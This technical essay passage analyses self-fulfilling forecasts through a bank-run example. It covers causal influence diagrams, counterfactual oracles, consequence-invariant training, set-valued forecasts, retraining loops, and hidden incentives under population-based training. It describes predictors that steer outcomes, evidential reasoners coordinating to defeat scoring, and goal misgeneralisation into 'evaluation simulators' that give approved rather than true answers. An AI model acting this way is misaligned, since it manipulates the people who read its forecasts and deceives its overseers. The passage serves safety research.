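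A published answer gets its own variable, Q̃, separate from the estimate Q, and the predictor learns to treat publication as an intervention. In the bank-run example, a correct predictor gives

Q(run | accounts, do(Q̃ = 0.3)) = 0.246

and a chance of 0.3 if the newspaper publishes nothing. In other words, it learns the reaction function f. Because publication counts as an intervention, a published 0.9 changes what the predictor expects depositors to do but not its beliefs about the loans.

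To teach this, Bengio and colleagues suggest staging toy situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the dataset. They also suggest splitting the objective in two. One part fits the predictor's explanations to the past. The other extends those explanations to the future but cannot change them, so a forecast's effects never shape the explanations.

Learning f is still hard. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) calls evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately an open problem. Suppose all the records come from years in which the newspaper printed 1. A causal model can at least represent the possibility that the forecasts caused the runs. But the records don't show how depositors would react to a report of 0.1, so the posterior for that case depends heavily on the prior.

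### The design as an influence diagram

Bengio and colleagues do not draw an influence diagram, so what follows is one possible reading of their design. Let E be the fixed dataset, including this bank's accounts, P the posterior, D the predictor's estimate, A the published answer, and U the score, which is −J:

C → E → P → U, E → D → U, D → A → R → Y, C → Y

This graph is much like the one for the forecaster scored against a model, with the posterior in place of the model's estimate. No path leads from the published answer, the depositors or the run to the score, so the graph admits no control incentive on any of them. The predictor cannot influence the posterior either, because P is not downstream of D. The dataset is requisite, and the path C → E → D gives the desired response to the loans.

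It would be easy to bring the incentive back by accident. If the developers trained several versions and kept the one whose published forecasts came true most often, they would add the arrow Y → U. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid selecting versions by their results after release, as well as training on those results. (Outcomes may enter the dataset of a later training run, which the next section takes up.)

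### Relabelling the future

The path test applies to a diagram that somebody has drawn. Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance, a property of the predictor and its training that does not depend on a particular diagram.

Consider all possible histories of the world, with the prior probability of each. A relabelling σ exchanges histories with one another. It must leave the past unchanged and preserve all the prior probabilities. For example, σ might swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

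Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

so it gives the same probability to a statement and to its relabelled version. An objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor that answers each query as Q answers the relabelled one. Training is consequence-invariant if an update from σQ to σQ′ is always as likely as the update from Q to Q′.

Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but publishing one's forecasts makes heads more likely and publishing the other's makes tails more likely. An objective that favours the first because its designers like heads would favour the second if heads and tails were swapped. The definition excludes this objective because its values change under the relabelling.

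The posterior is consequence-invariant because σ changes neither the prior nor the data, which lie in the past. A useless predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also consequence-invariant. A partly trained network almost certainly is not, because its errors will not be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the objective and the training process to be invariant, but do not require this of every predictor produced during training.

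### The random walk

The main example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be to the right. If that probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, the marker moves right with the published probability. If it is lower than 0.25, the marker moves right with probability 0.25, and if it is higher than 0.75, with probability 0.75.

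Every forecast from 0.25 to 0.75 is self-consistent, so a predictor could steer the marker while always giving correct probabilities. For example, it could bring the marker to +5 by forecasting 0.75 whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right.

Now let σ swap left and right. Provided the prior treats all published forecasts as equally likely, this swap preserves it. Invariance then requires the forecasts at mirrored positions to add up to 1:

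Q(right | z) + Q(right | −z) = 1

The steering predictor forecasts 0.75 at both −3 and +3. These add up to 1.5, so the predictor is not consequence-invariant. The same argument applies to any predictor that steers from all positions towards a single target other than zero.

The equation does not rule out steering towards zero, because the mirror swap leaves zero where it is. A predictor that forecasts 0.25 at every positive position, 0.75 at every negative one and 0.5 at zero satisfies the equation, and in the long run it keeps the marker within one step of zero about 78% of the time. If it always forecast 0.5 instead, a marker that started at zero would be about 8 steps away, on average, after 100 steps. A predictor could also satisfy the equation while pushing the marker towards +5 from the right half of the line and towards −5 from the left half.

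A second version gives more protection because it has more symmetry. The positions form a circle, and a random draw after the predictor's release sets the starting point. Every rotation of the circle is then a valid relabelling, so an invariant predictor cannot favour any position.

The protection also depends on the prior. Bengio and colleagues note that if the prior assigned probability 1 to a particular set of forecasts being published, the posterior would reproduce those forecasts, even if they steered the marker, and would still count as invariant.

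In the bank-run example, swapping "run" and "no run" is not a valid relabelling, because depositors do not react symmetrically. Reporting a 0.6 chance of a run leaves a 0.4 chance of no run, while reporting a 0.4 chance of a run leads to a 0.355 chance of one. If depositors reacted symmetrically, the two resulting chances would be equal. Invariance under the swap therefore cannot rule out a preference between forecasts that calm depositors and forecasts that alarm them. The main safeguard is that the diagram has no arrow from the outcome to the score.

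Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence-invariant training is a strong requirement and is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. To show a violation, a tester must find a symmetry of the whole world that moves the relevant events. The exact relation between this formal property and the plain rule against rewarding consequences is also unsettled. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, adds that its argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor.

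### Which forecast to publish

The predictor can estimate what would follow any published number, but something still has to decide which number to print. Bengio and colleagues want the published forecast q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

which is self-consistency as judged by the predictor. For the bank run, the solutions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A surrounding program, the Scaffold, selects one of them.

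If there is no solution, the Scaffold can publish a forecast whose error is close to the smallest possible. That can have large side effects. Suppose the central bank rescues the troubled bank whenever the published forecast is above 0.5, making the chance of a run 0.2 after such a forecast and 0.8 otherwise. Among whole percentages, a forecast of 0.5 has the smallest error, 0.3, and leads to a 0.8 chance of a run. Publishing 0.51 instead would raise the error to 0.31 but cut the chance of a run to 0.2.

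The Scaffold's rule determines whether it is a decision-maker with a control incentive of its own. If the rule ignores what will happen to the bank, the published answer A is an ordinary structure node, and the Scaffold gains nothing from a run or its absence. If the Scaffold instead prints whichever self-consistent forecast has the lowest predicted chance of a run, A is a decision node with its own utility, and the model the Scaffold uses to choose contains the path A → R → Y → U. In that case it prints 0.1 because that number makes a run less likely, so it has a control incentive on the run.

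Bengio and colleagues accept this. They want to keep hidden goals out of the predictor, but they allow the Scaffold to pursue goals if its criteria are explicit and audited. The permitted criteria include how close a forecast is to being self-consistent and how much harm the predictor expects from it. The first criterion cannot distinguish between the three bank-run forecasts.

The Scaffold also contains a guardrail, which withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with publishing nothing. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the harm is a bank run, publishing a forecast of 0.9 raises the log-odds by 3.04 and publishing 0.6 raises them by 1.25, while publishing 0.1 lowers them. With a threshold of 1, the newspaper could print only the forecast of 0.1.

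This makes the influence easier to inspect, because anyone can read the rule and dispute it. An audit cannot settle whether a newspaper should choose its forecasts to protect a bank. The predictor also supplies the harm estimates, so its mistakes can affect the choice of forecast even though it has no incentive to make them.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that doesn't depend on consequences, such as picking the self-consistent forecast that is least committal about the future. If that means the one nearest to even odds, the newspaper would print 0.6. The program would have no goal for the bank, but a run would be twice as likely as with no forecast.

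### Publishing a set of probabilities

Heitzig instead proposes publishing a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that a capable system cannot exploit a choice among self-consistent forecasts.

Let f(C) now be the chance of a run after the newspaper publishes the set C, and let f(∅) be the chance if it publishes nothing. Requiring only that f(C) lie in C does not determine a single answer. {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this condition, and neither contains a smaller set that does, so there is no unique smallest set to choose. The full range from 0 to 1 also meets it but gives readers no information.

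Heitzig's stronger condition allows for readers who narrow the answer down and act on only part of it. Define

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

F(C) is the set of all probabilities that could result if readers adopted some subset of C, including the empty set. C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. Every subset readers might adopt then leads to a probability in C, and every probability in C results from adopting some subset.

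A smallest such set always exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem. The theorem applies because a larger set has more parts, so C₁ ⊆ C₂ implies F(C₁) ⊆ F(C₂).

1. Take all the sets C with F(C) ⊆ C. There is at least one, the full range from 0 to 1. Let M be the part they all have in common.
2. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since F(M) lies inside all of them, F(M) ⊆ M.
3. Applying F again gives F(F(M)) ⊆ F(M). So F(M) is itself one of the sets in step 1, and therefore M ⊆ F(M).
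4. Hence F(M) = M. Any other strongly self-consistent set is also among those in step 1, so it contains M.

The smallest set is never empty, because it must contain f(∅). If readers do not react at all, it contains only the ordinary estimate.

The answer can be awkward to print. If depositors react only to the highest number in the set, the bank-run answer is an endless list (0.3, 0.246, 0.195, 0.155 and so on) that approaches 0.1 without reaching it. Heitzig therefore also considers a version that allows only intervals and replaces F(C) with the smallest closed interval containing all the reactions.

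A theorem gives the answer for intervals under two assumptions. The first is that the chance of a run changes continuously with a single published number and never falls as that number rises. The second is that the reaction to an interval always lies within the range of reactions to the single numbers in it. The answer is then the interval between f(∅) and the self-consistent forecast reached by starting at f(∅) and repeatedly replacing each forecast with the chance it produces.

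### The bank run as an interval

In the bank run example, assume that depositors react to an interval as if they had read its midpoint, and that f(∅), the chance of a run when nobody reads a forecast, is 0.3. Repeated replacement gives 0.3, 0.246, 0.195, 0.155, 0.127 and so on, down to 0.1, so the answer is the interval from 0.1 to 0.3.

The reaction function falls very slightly between 0 and about 0.007, so it does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. The result still holds because the function rises everywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, and the calculation stays within that range. After the newspaper prints "0.1 to 0.3", the chance of a run is f(0.2) = 0.158, which is inside the interval. The answer would be the same if depositors reacted to either end of the interval instead.

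The result changes if uncertainty itself frightens depositors. Suppose the chance of a run rises by an extra amount equal to the interval's width, up to a maximum of 1. Printing "0.1 to 0.3" then leads to a chance of 0.358, which is outside the interval. Widening the interval to include that value frightens depositors further, and the smallest self-consistent interval runs from 0.1 to 1, which is correct but almost useless.

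The smallest interval also leaves out 0.6 and 0.9, which are self-consistent as single forecasts. Heitzig defends this, arguing that someone starting from f(∅) would never arrive at them. He also offers an "even-handed" variant, the smallest self-consistent set that contains f(∅) and every self-consistent single forecast. For the bank run, that set is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Rule | Published answer | Chance of a run |
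|---|---|---|
| Publish nothing | none | 0.3 |
| Lowest predicted chance of a run | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nearest to even odds | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Smallest interval | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.158 |
| Even-handed interval | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.476 |

*Answers for the same bank under different rules, if depositors react to an interval's midpoint.*

Heitzig calls the choice between the two kinds of set "a real modelling decision" and points out that neither leaves the system anything to choose. But for this bank the decision triples the chance of a run, so the designers now influence the outcome instead of the predictor.

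A small change in f(∅) can also greatly change the smallest interval. If the chance of a run without a forecast were 0.59, the newspaper would print "0.1 to 0.59" and the chance of a run would become 0.29. If it were 0.61, the newspaper would print "0.61 to 0.9" and the chance would become 0.78. Near that threshold, an error of two percentage points in the predictor's estimate of f(∅) could determine whether the bank survived, even though nobody had given the predictor a choice of answers.

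The predictor's training therefore still matters. Heitzig suggests training a network to estimate f for hypothetical answers, scoring it against real outcomes, and leaving the choice of set to a separate search. This arrangement admits a control incentive under the path test, because the network's estimates determine which set the newspaper prints, depositors react to that set, and the resulting run affects the network's score. To address this, Heitzig proposes letting no training signal pass back through the search's choice, so that each update treats the published set as given. Even then, there are outcomes only for the sets the newspaper prints, and Heitzig leaves open how the network should learn what would have followed the others.

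## Whether the diagram is right: missing arrows and the choice of decision node

The control test checks for a chain of arrows from the report to the outcome and on to the score. Adding an arrow to a diagram can create such a chain but never break one, so extra arrows may cause a false alarm, and missing arrows can let a design that rewards steering pass the test. The effect on the response test is less predictable because an added arrow can either create or remove a response incentive. For example, an arrow that let the predictor see the loans directly would remove the response incentive for the accounts.

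### Paths that nobody drew

The counterfactual oracle passed the control test because depositors never see the forecasts that the newspaper scores. If a clerk sometimes leaks a hidden forecast, the diagram for the scored weeks has the arrow D → R as well as Y → U, and it admits a control incentive on the run.

The damage depends on how often the clerk leaks hidden forecasts. Without leaks, the best report is 0.3. If a tenth of the hidden forecasts leak, and depositors react to them as they would to printed ones, it falls to about 0.27. If half of them leak, it falls to about 0.12, although the chance of a run in the scored weeks is then 0.20.

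One overlooked arrow can undo the other designs too.

| Design that passed | What the diagram left out | Path that opens |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle, scored weeks | someone leaks hidden forecasts | D → R → Y → U |
| Score based on a model's estimate m | developers refit m to new outcomes before scoring | D → R → Y → m → U |
| Score based on an overseer's approval | the overseer waits to see whether a run follows | D → R → Y → approval → U |
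| Training on old cases | developers keep the version with the best live record | D → R → Y → live record |

The last row is easy to miss because it involves no change to the training. Suppose the developers have four versions, which print 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1 for the original bank. Their average live scores are 0.82, 0.62, 0.82 and 0.89, so the developers keep the one that prints 1, even if nobody trained it to influence depositors. A commenter on *Predictors as Agents* makes the general point that trying many random parameter settings and keeping the best performer would favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Gradient-based learning, which improves predictions only locally, would not necessarily favour them.

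Published forecasts can also shape later training data. The design by Bengio and colleagues lets outcomes enter the dataset of a later training run, which adds the path D₁ → R → Y → E₂ → U₂, where E₂ is the new dataset and U₂ is the next run's score. If each run maximises only its own score, this path gives the first predictor no incentive to influence the outcome, because it never receives U₂, but the path can give that incentive to something that maximises the sum of scores over runs. Whether the diagram shows an incentive through this path therefore depends on what the modeller treats as the decision-maker.

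### One retraining loop, three decision nodes

Suppose the developers fit a new version each year to the previous year's records, then publish its forecasts. In the drift model used earlier, let the chance of a run be 0.3 if nobody reads the forecast, and let α be 0.25, so that publishing a forecast of p makes the chance 0.25p + 0.225. If the first version's forecast is 1, runs follow 47.5% of the time, and the second version's forecast is 0.475. The third forecast is 0.344, the fourth is 0.311, and later ones approach 0.3.

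If the decision is a single answer that the new version gives to a case in last year's records, the outcome is already known. The only path is then D → U, so the design passes. The best answer is last year's frequency.

The decision can also be the choice of a whole policy, as Everitt and colleagues note of the single decision in their diagrams. If one policy stays in force for years, it determines both what depositors read and what the developers later score. When the policy's utility is its total score on the records it helps to produce, there is a path from the policy through the depositors and the run to the score. The best constant forecast is then 0.2, which leads to a 0.275 chance of a run and scores 0.59. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.58.

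The decision could also be the training procedure. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies retraining with an extra penalty of δ times the squared forecast. The purpose is to make retraining settle down even when people react very strongly to predictions. In this example, the forecasts settle at

0.225/(0.75 + δ)

which is 0.3 without a penalty and 0.2 when δ is 0.375. If the developers run the whole loop with several values of δ and keep the one with the best live score, they will choose 0.375. They end up with the same distorted forecast as the best policy, although no yearly fit could change the records it was fitted to.

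| Decision | Control incentive on the run | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One answer to a recorded case | no | settles at 0.3 |
| A policy scored on the records it produces | yes | 0.2 |
| The penalty δ, chosen by live score | yes | settles at 0.2 |

*Three analyses of the same yearly retraining, with the forecast each favours.*

As *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) also notes, a fixed point of retraining need not be the optimal report.

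Retraining can still determine what happens to a bank when no decision node has a control incentive. With the original reaction function, yearly refitting moves later forecasts down towards 0.1 if the first forecast is 0.59, and up towards 0.9 if it is 0.61.

### Finding what adapts

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a principled way to choose the decision node. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. By this definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with its design process is. Similarly, a frozen predictor is generally not an agent, while its training process is.

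We can test this in the newspaper example by reducing the depositors' reaction from α = 0.25 to 0.1 and rerunning everything. A frozen forecast stays the same, and yearly retraining without a penalty still settles at 0.3. But the search over penalties now picks a δ of about 0.08, and the forecast settles at 0.275 instead of 0.2. The search adapts to how depositors react, so the decision node belongs at the search.

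Kenton and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm. They give every variable a second node for its mechanism, the rule that sets its value. A decision's mechanism is its policy. Experimenters change one mechanism at a time and record which others respond. To check that a policy responds because of the decision's effects, they cut the decision off from those effects and see whether the response stops.

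The paper proves that this procedure recovers the correct diagram, assuming, among other things, that agents are optimal and that every mechanism can be intervened on. Such interventions are feasible in a software simulation but not with a real bank's depositors, where the test is more useful as a thought experiment. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the score is missing from the diagram, the algorithm will label its parents, such as the run, as utilities.

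Kenton and colleagues also conclude that path tests are reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism. Their example is the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. If its user model is learned from ordinary browsing records, a change in how posts alter people's opinions will change the model, and through it the recommender's policy. The diagram is the same as it would be for a user model that excludes this influence, so the path test passes both. Yearly retraining violates the same condition, because the depositors' reactions determine the records that the next version must fit.

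A wrong decision node can hide an incentive. In an actor-critic system, a critic estimates the reward for each possible action and an actor takes the action with the highest estimate. Paul Christiano pointed out that a diagram of such a system can look reasonable while treating only the critic as an agent. The path test then finds no control incentive on the world or the reward, even though the system as a whole acts to influence both.

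The newspaper could build such a system by accident. One program accurately estimates the score that each forecast would earn if printed, and another prints the forecast with the highest estimate. The first program is designed only to be accurate and the second only uses its estimates, but together they print a forecast of 1. Kenton and colleagues show that we can detect the incentive with a coarser diagram, in which one agent chooses the action to maximize its reward.

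Their test can err in the other direction, because they suggest treating adaptation to people's reactions as a sign of goal-directed influence. An accurate forecast may also have to allow for readers' reactions, as in the earlier central bank example. Plain retraining would adapt to those reactions in that example, even though it doesn't reward steering. Adaptation is therefore more reliable evidence of where to put the decision node than of what the decision is for.

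### Similar predictors

A hidden forecast may match one that people read. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices in a world where nobody sees its answer but everyone sees the other oracle's.

Suppose two newspapers do this for the original bank, and each hides 1% of its forecasts by a separate random draw. Whenever one newspaper scores its oracle, the other's forecast is almost certainly in print. If depositors react to that forecast as before, the best report is close to f(p), where p is the other oracle's report. A lone oracle would report 0.3, but as these two adjust to each other, both end up reporting about 0.10 or both about 0.88, depending on where they start.

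A single oracle can produce the same effect. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators who are denied an answer will ask again in different words. The public then reads the second answer, while the newspaper is used to score the first.

The hidden answer does not cause the published one in either case. If someone secretly replaced the hidden answer with a different number, depositors would still read the same published answer. A causal graph therefore has no arrow between the two. The modeller can draw the shared training as a common cause, but the control test covers only directed paths, and an influence diagram treats the decision as a free choice.

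Some reasoners would still count the connection. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) defines the two main theories of choice. Causal decision theory recommends the act a with the highest E(U(a)), the expected utility if an intervention set the act to a. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest E(U | A = a), the expected utility among cases where the act is a. The standard example is a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Even if smoking were harmless, smokers would get cancer more often, and an evidential reasoner would count that against smoking.

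Suppose each newspaper's oracle reasons this way and expects the other to give the same answer. Each oracle then evaluates a report of 1 by assuming that depositors will read a forecast of 1 in the other paper. That report has an expected score of 0.88 in a scored week, which no other report exceeds. A report of 0.3, for comparison, has an expected score of 0.62. Both oracles therefore report 1, just as they would if the newspapers scored the forecasts they published.

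In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they effectively assume causal decision theory in their diagrams. Their finding that an incentive is absent may not hold for an agent that uses evidential decision theory.

According to an argument from forum discussions of self-confirming predictions, a predictor could find a self-consistent forecast without using evidential reasoning or even modeling itself. In the argument's example, a predictor writes a story about the future and revises it until it is as plausible as possible. The predictor has information about another system whose public forecasts nearly always come true. A story in which that system gets something wrong seems implausible, so the predictor revises the system's forecast or the events that follow until they agree, which makes the forecast self-consistent.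 The argument's proponent conceded that this might not always happen, since a change that fixes one part of the story may spoil another.

One reply is that developers can prevent this by scoring only answers that nobody could have read before the outcome. Two newspapers would need to use one shared random draw to decide when to hide both forecasts. Each newspaper's oracle then does best to report 0.3, even if it treats its answer as evidence about the other oracle's answer. Another remedy is to ask what would happen if people ignored every predictor. Both remedies seem sound, but a shared draw requires everyone who runs a similar system to cooperate.

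Careful scoring also does not determine how a trained predictor reasons in new situations. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal reasoning by default, because the outcomes in the training data are the same whatever the predictor answers. But they add that a capable evidential reasoner would give the same answers on those data. Such a reasoner could also defeat myopia, because it might accept a slightly worse score on one question as evidence that it will answer other questions in ways that help with this one.

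### Which arrows designers can vouch for

Everitt and colleagues accept that the modeller must know the causal relationships to use their method, but reply that many of these follow directly from the design of the system and its objective. In the standard diagram, this reply is good for the arrows into the report and the score, because the developers decide what the predictor observes and what they score. It is weaker for D → R and R → Y, which depend on clerks, depositors and rival newspapers.

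Designs are therefore safer when they rely on arrows that the developers control. A counterfactual oracle keeps Y → U in scored weeks and works only if nobody reads the hidden forecasts. A forecaster scored against a fixed model has no such arrow, so a leaked forecast cannot create a control incentive on the run. Its developers only have to keep new outcomes out of the model.

Everitt and colleagues also concede that relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams. A new newspaper's forecasts may have no effect until a few successes win it readers, so a diagram that is correct in the first year may be missing the arrow D → R by the third. In the 2019 paper, they suggest using decision trees, which are less compact, when earlier events determine the later structure. If the structure is merely uncertain, they recommend repeating the analysis for several possible diagrams.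 For the control test, a single diagram containing every arrow that anyone thinks possible is enough, provided the arrows form no loop, but it produces more false alarms.

Retraining records can sometimes reveal a missing arrow. Hardt proves that if reactions have the same form as in the drift model, two rounds of retraining are enough to measure their strength. In the yearly example, the forecast fell by 0.525 in the first round and by 0.131 in the second. The second change divided by the first is 0.25, which is α. If depositors had ignored the forecasts, the first round would have moved the forecast to 0.3 and the second would have left it there. The method needs stable conditions, because if the bank's loans also got worse between rounds, that would move the forecast too, and the ratio would no longer isolate the effect of publication.

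## From optimal policies to trained predictors

Even a correct diagram describes only what an optimal policy would do. Training produces one system, which may fall short of the optimum or behave differently once people read its answers. A trained predictor may therefore fail to respond to an incentive that is present, or influence the outcome even though its training never rewarded doing so.

### Hidden incentives

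*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports early experiments on the first possibility. It calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner that would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and otherwise "hidden". A learner "pursues" the incentive if it ends up behaving that way. The path test addresses only whether an incentive is present. Whether it is hidden depends on how the developers train the system.

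A learner that is too small or trained too briefly may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive. To rule this out, Krueger and colleagues designed two "unit tests" so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals.

In the first test, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best predictions for the current step are 0 and 0. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 and 0 then gives an average loss of 2 per step. Predicting 0 and slightly more than 0.5 gives only about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the squared error on the second number and removes the error on the first. A learner fails the test if it accepts the larger error on the second number to remove the error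 on the first, much as the bank-run predictor chooses a slightly wrong report that makes a run more certain.

Ordinary gradient descent passed the test. It adjusts the predictions after each step to reduce that step's error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop. This method trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. It also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The loss stayed the same, but large populations trained this way often failed the test.

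The second test uses an agent that learns only from its immediate reward. It plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperation counts as failure because the designers want an agent that ignores later rewards. The plain learner passed by defecting. Under population-based training, cooperation was common when the population was large and the intervals between replacements were short.

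Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the outer loop evaluates learners over several rounds, long enough for cooperation to benefit them. To isolate this effect, they replaced the outer loop with the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE, which maximised the summed reward over each interval. Agents then learned to cooperate only if the interval was longer than one round.

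But population-based training also produced cooperation when each interval was a single round, which the second explanation covers. In any round, a learner that has been cooperating gets 0 and one that has been defecting gets −0.5. Replacement therefore tends to preserve cooperators, even though each would get more in that round by defecting. Developers who keep the forecaster with the best live record select in the same way, because each forecaster's record reflects conditions that its own forecasts helped to create.

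An agent can fail the second test even without an outer loop. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, did so in 10 of 30 runs, but only when the agent had an artificial memory of a poorly rewarded defection and started in the cooperative state. Otherwise it always learned to defect, so the result is weak evidence that Q-learning would learn to act on such an incentive without this setup.

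The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices immediate reward, the benefit goes to whichever learner comes next. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of plain training, with some exceptions. With ten learners and one-round intervals, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

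Context swapping did not work in a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the accuracy of click predictions faster than plain training did, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than plain training did at the same accuracy. Swapping probably failed because the copies of the site drifted apart, so the best predictions for one copy were wrong for another. Some change in users' interests was built into the simulation, so the evidence for a revealed incentive is the difference between the two training methods.

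These learners were tiny; the recommender had one hidden layer of 100 units. The experiments show that changing the training method can reveal an incentive without changing the score, but not how often a large model would act on one. The *MONA* experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash used a more capable system, but ordinary training in that experiment explicitly rewarded the first step for what happened at the second.

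### Two kinds of gradient step

Oesterheld and colleagues explain why plain gradient descent tends not to exploit a predictor's influence. After a bank-run forecast, the software records whether there was a run and works out how a slightly different report would have scored against that record. It treats the outcome as a fixed number, although the report helped to cause it. Under the quadratic score, the average step is then proportional to

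4(f(p) − p)

which is zero only at a self-consistent report. A step that allowed for the readers' reaction would instead follow the slope of the expected score S(p, f(p)):

4(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(4p − 2)

The extra term is the gain from moving the outcome. When the report is 0.9, the first expression is zero, so training stops there. The second is about 1.02, so training keeps raising the report until it reaches 1.

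With small steps, the two methods lead to these reports in the original bank-run example:

| Starting report | Outcome treated as fixed | Reaction taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

Starting from a report of 0.55, the first method ends with a 0.1 chance of a run and the second with a 0.946 chance, although both use the same score and the same readers. The second method does not always find the best report either. Starting from 0.3, it gets stuck at 0.03, which scores 0.844, although a report of 1 would score 0.892.

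Repeated risk minimisation goes further in each round and replaces the report p with f(p), the best report for the outcomes just observed. The yearly refitting without a penalty in the previous section works this way. Refitting that starts near a self-consistent report converges to it if the slope of f there is between −1 and 1. In the bank-run example, the slope is 0.4 at 0.1, 0.64 at 0.9 and 1.225 at 0.6, which is why refitting moved away from 0.6.

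Repeated refitting does not always converge. If readers do the opposite of what the newspaper predicts, so that f(p) = 1 − p, a first forecast of 0.3 makes later forecasts alternate between 0.7 and 0.3. Small gradient steps would reach the self-consistent report of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove convergence only for steps that start close enough to a self-consistent report, and only if the readers' response there is weak enough.

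A third result is that, under some continuity and boundedness conditions, average regret falls to zero if and only if the average error of the forecasts does. Regret is how much better an expert would have scored on the same outcomes if the expert knew the probabilities that the predictor's reports produced, but not how each event would turn out.

A newspaper that always prints 1 has a lasting regret of about 0.006 per forecast, because an expert would have said 0.946. One that always prints 0.1 has no lasting regret, even though its average score is lower. These results assume that the expert's reports would not have changed the outcomes. If they could have, low regret would require the highest-scoring report.

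Reinforcement learning can also lead to the highest-scoring report. A policy-gradient method tries various reports and makes the ones that scored well more likely. It does not separate a report's accuracy from its effect on readers, so it reinforces a report of 1 that helped to cause a run. A predictor can reach the same result by learning the average score of every report by trial and then printing the report with the highest average.

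This is consistent with the second unit test, where plain REINFORCE, itself a policy-gradient method, passed. In that test, each move affected only the next round's reward. In a bank run, however, depositors react before the newspaper scores the report, so even a learner that considers only its immediate reward would benefit from influencing them.

The distinction matters for language models because developers already train forecasters by reinforcement learning. On questions whose outcomes are already settled, policy-gradient steps and gradient descent on the score favour the same honest report. If developers applied a policy-gradient method to forecasts that people read before the outcome was settled, the training steps could reflect an incentive to influence the outcome, which gradient descent on the score would leave out.

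A predictor trained by gradient descent on the score may still learn to influence what it predicts. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a search that judged learning algorithms by their accumulated score would favour one that maximised S(p, f(p)) directly. They add that, in new situations, a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

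This last problem is called goal misgeneralisation. Friedl and colleagues define a system as misgeneralising if it is optimal for the training objective in every training situation, but in new situations competently pursues some other goal and does very badly on the original one. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a familiar example. Goal misgeneralisation differs from an ordinary failure on unfamiliar data because the system remains competent.

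The two frozen bank-run predictors compared earlier are another possible case. Their goals fit the old cases equally well, but once people read the forecasts, one predictor reports 0.3 and the other reports 1. If the goal is to predict what would happen with no readers, a report of 1 scores −0.40, compared with 0.58 for a report of 0.3.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general lemma about such cases. Suppose the right goal and a wrong goal have the same optimal policies in all the training situations but diverge badly elsewhere, and the training method may output any system that is optimal in training. Then it may output one that pursues the wrong goal. To prove this, take a system that is optimal for the wrong goal everywhere. It is also optimal for the right goal throughout training, so by assumption the method may output it.

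Their impossibility theorem applies the lemma to honesty. It has three premises:

1. The training objective rewards answers that match an evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations.
3. The training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it may output any of them.

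Training may produce an "evaluation simulator", a system that gives the answer the evaluator would approve instead of the one it considers most likely. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the labels fit both "is this code correct?" and "would the engineer call it correct?" The answers to these two questions differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

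The same thing happens in the earlier example of the auditor who trusts a famous firm, if the firm vouched only for sound loans during training. All the auditor's verdicts would then be correct, so a predictor that learned to copy them would look honest until the firm vouched for bad loans.

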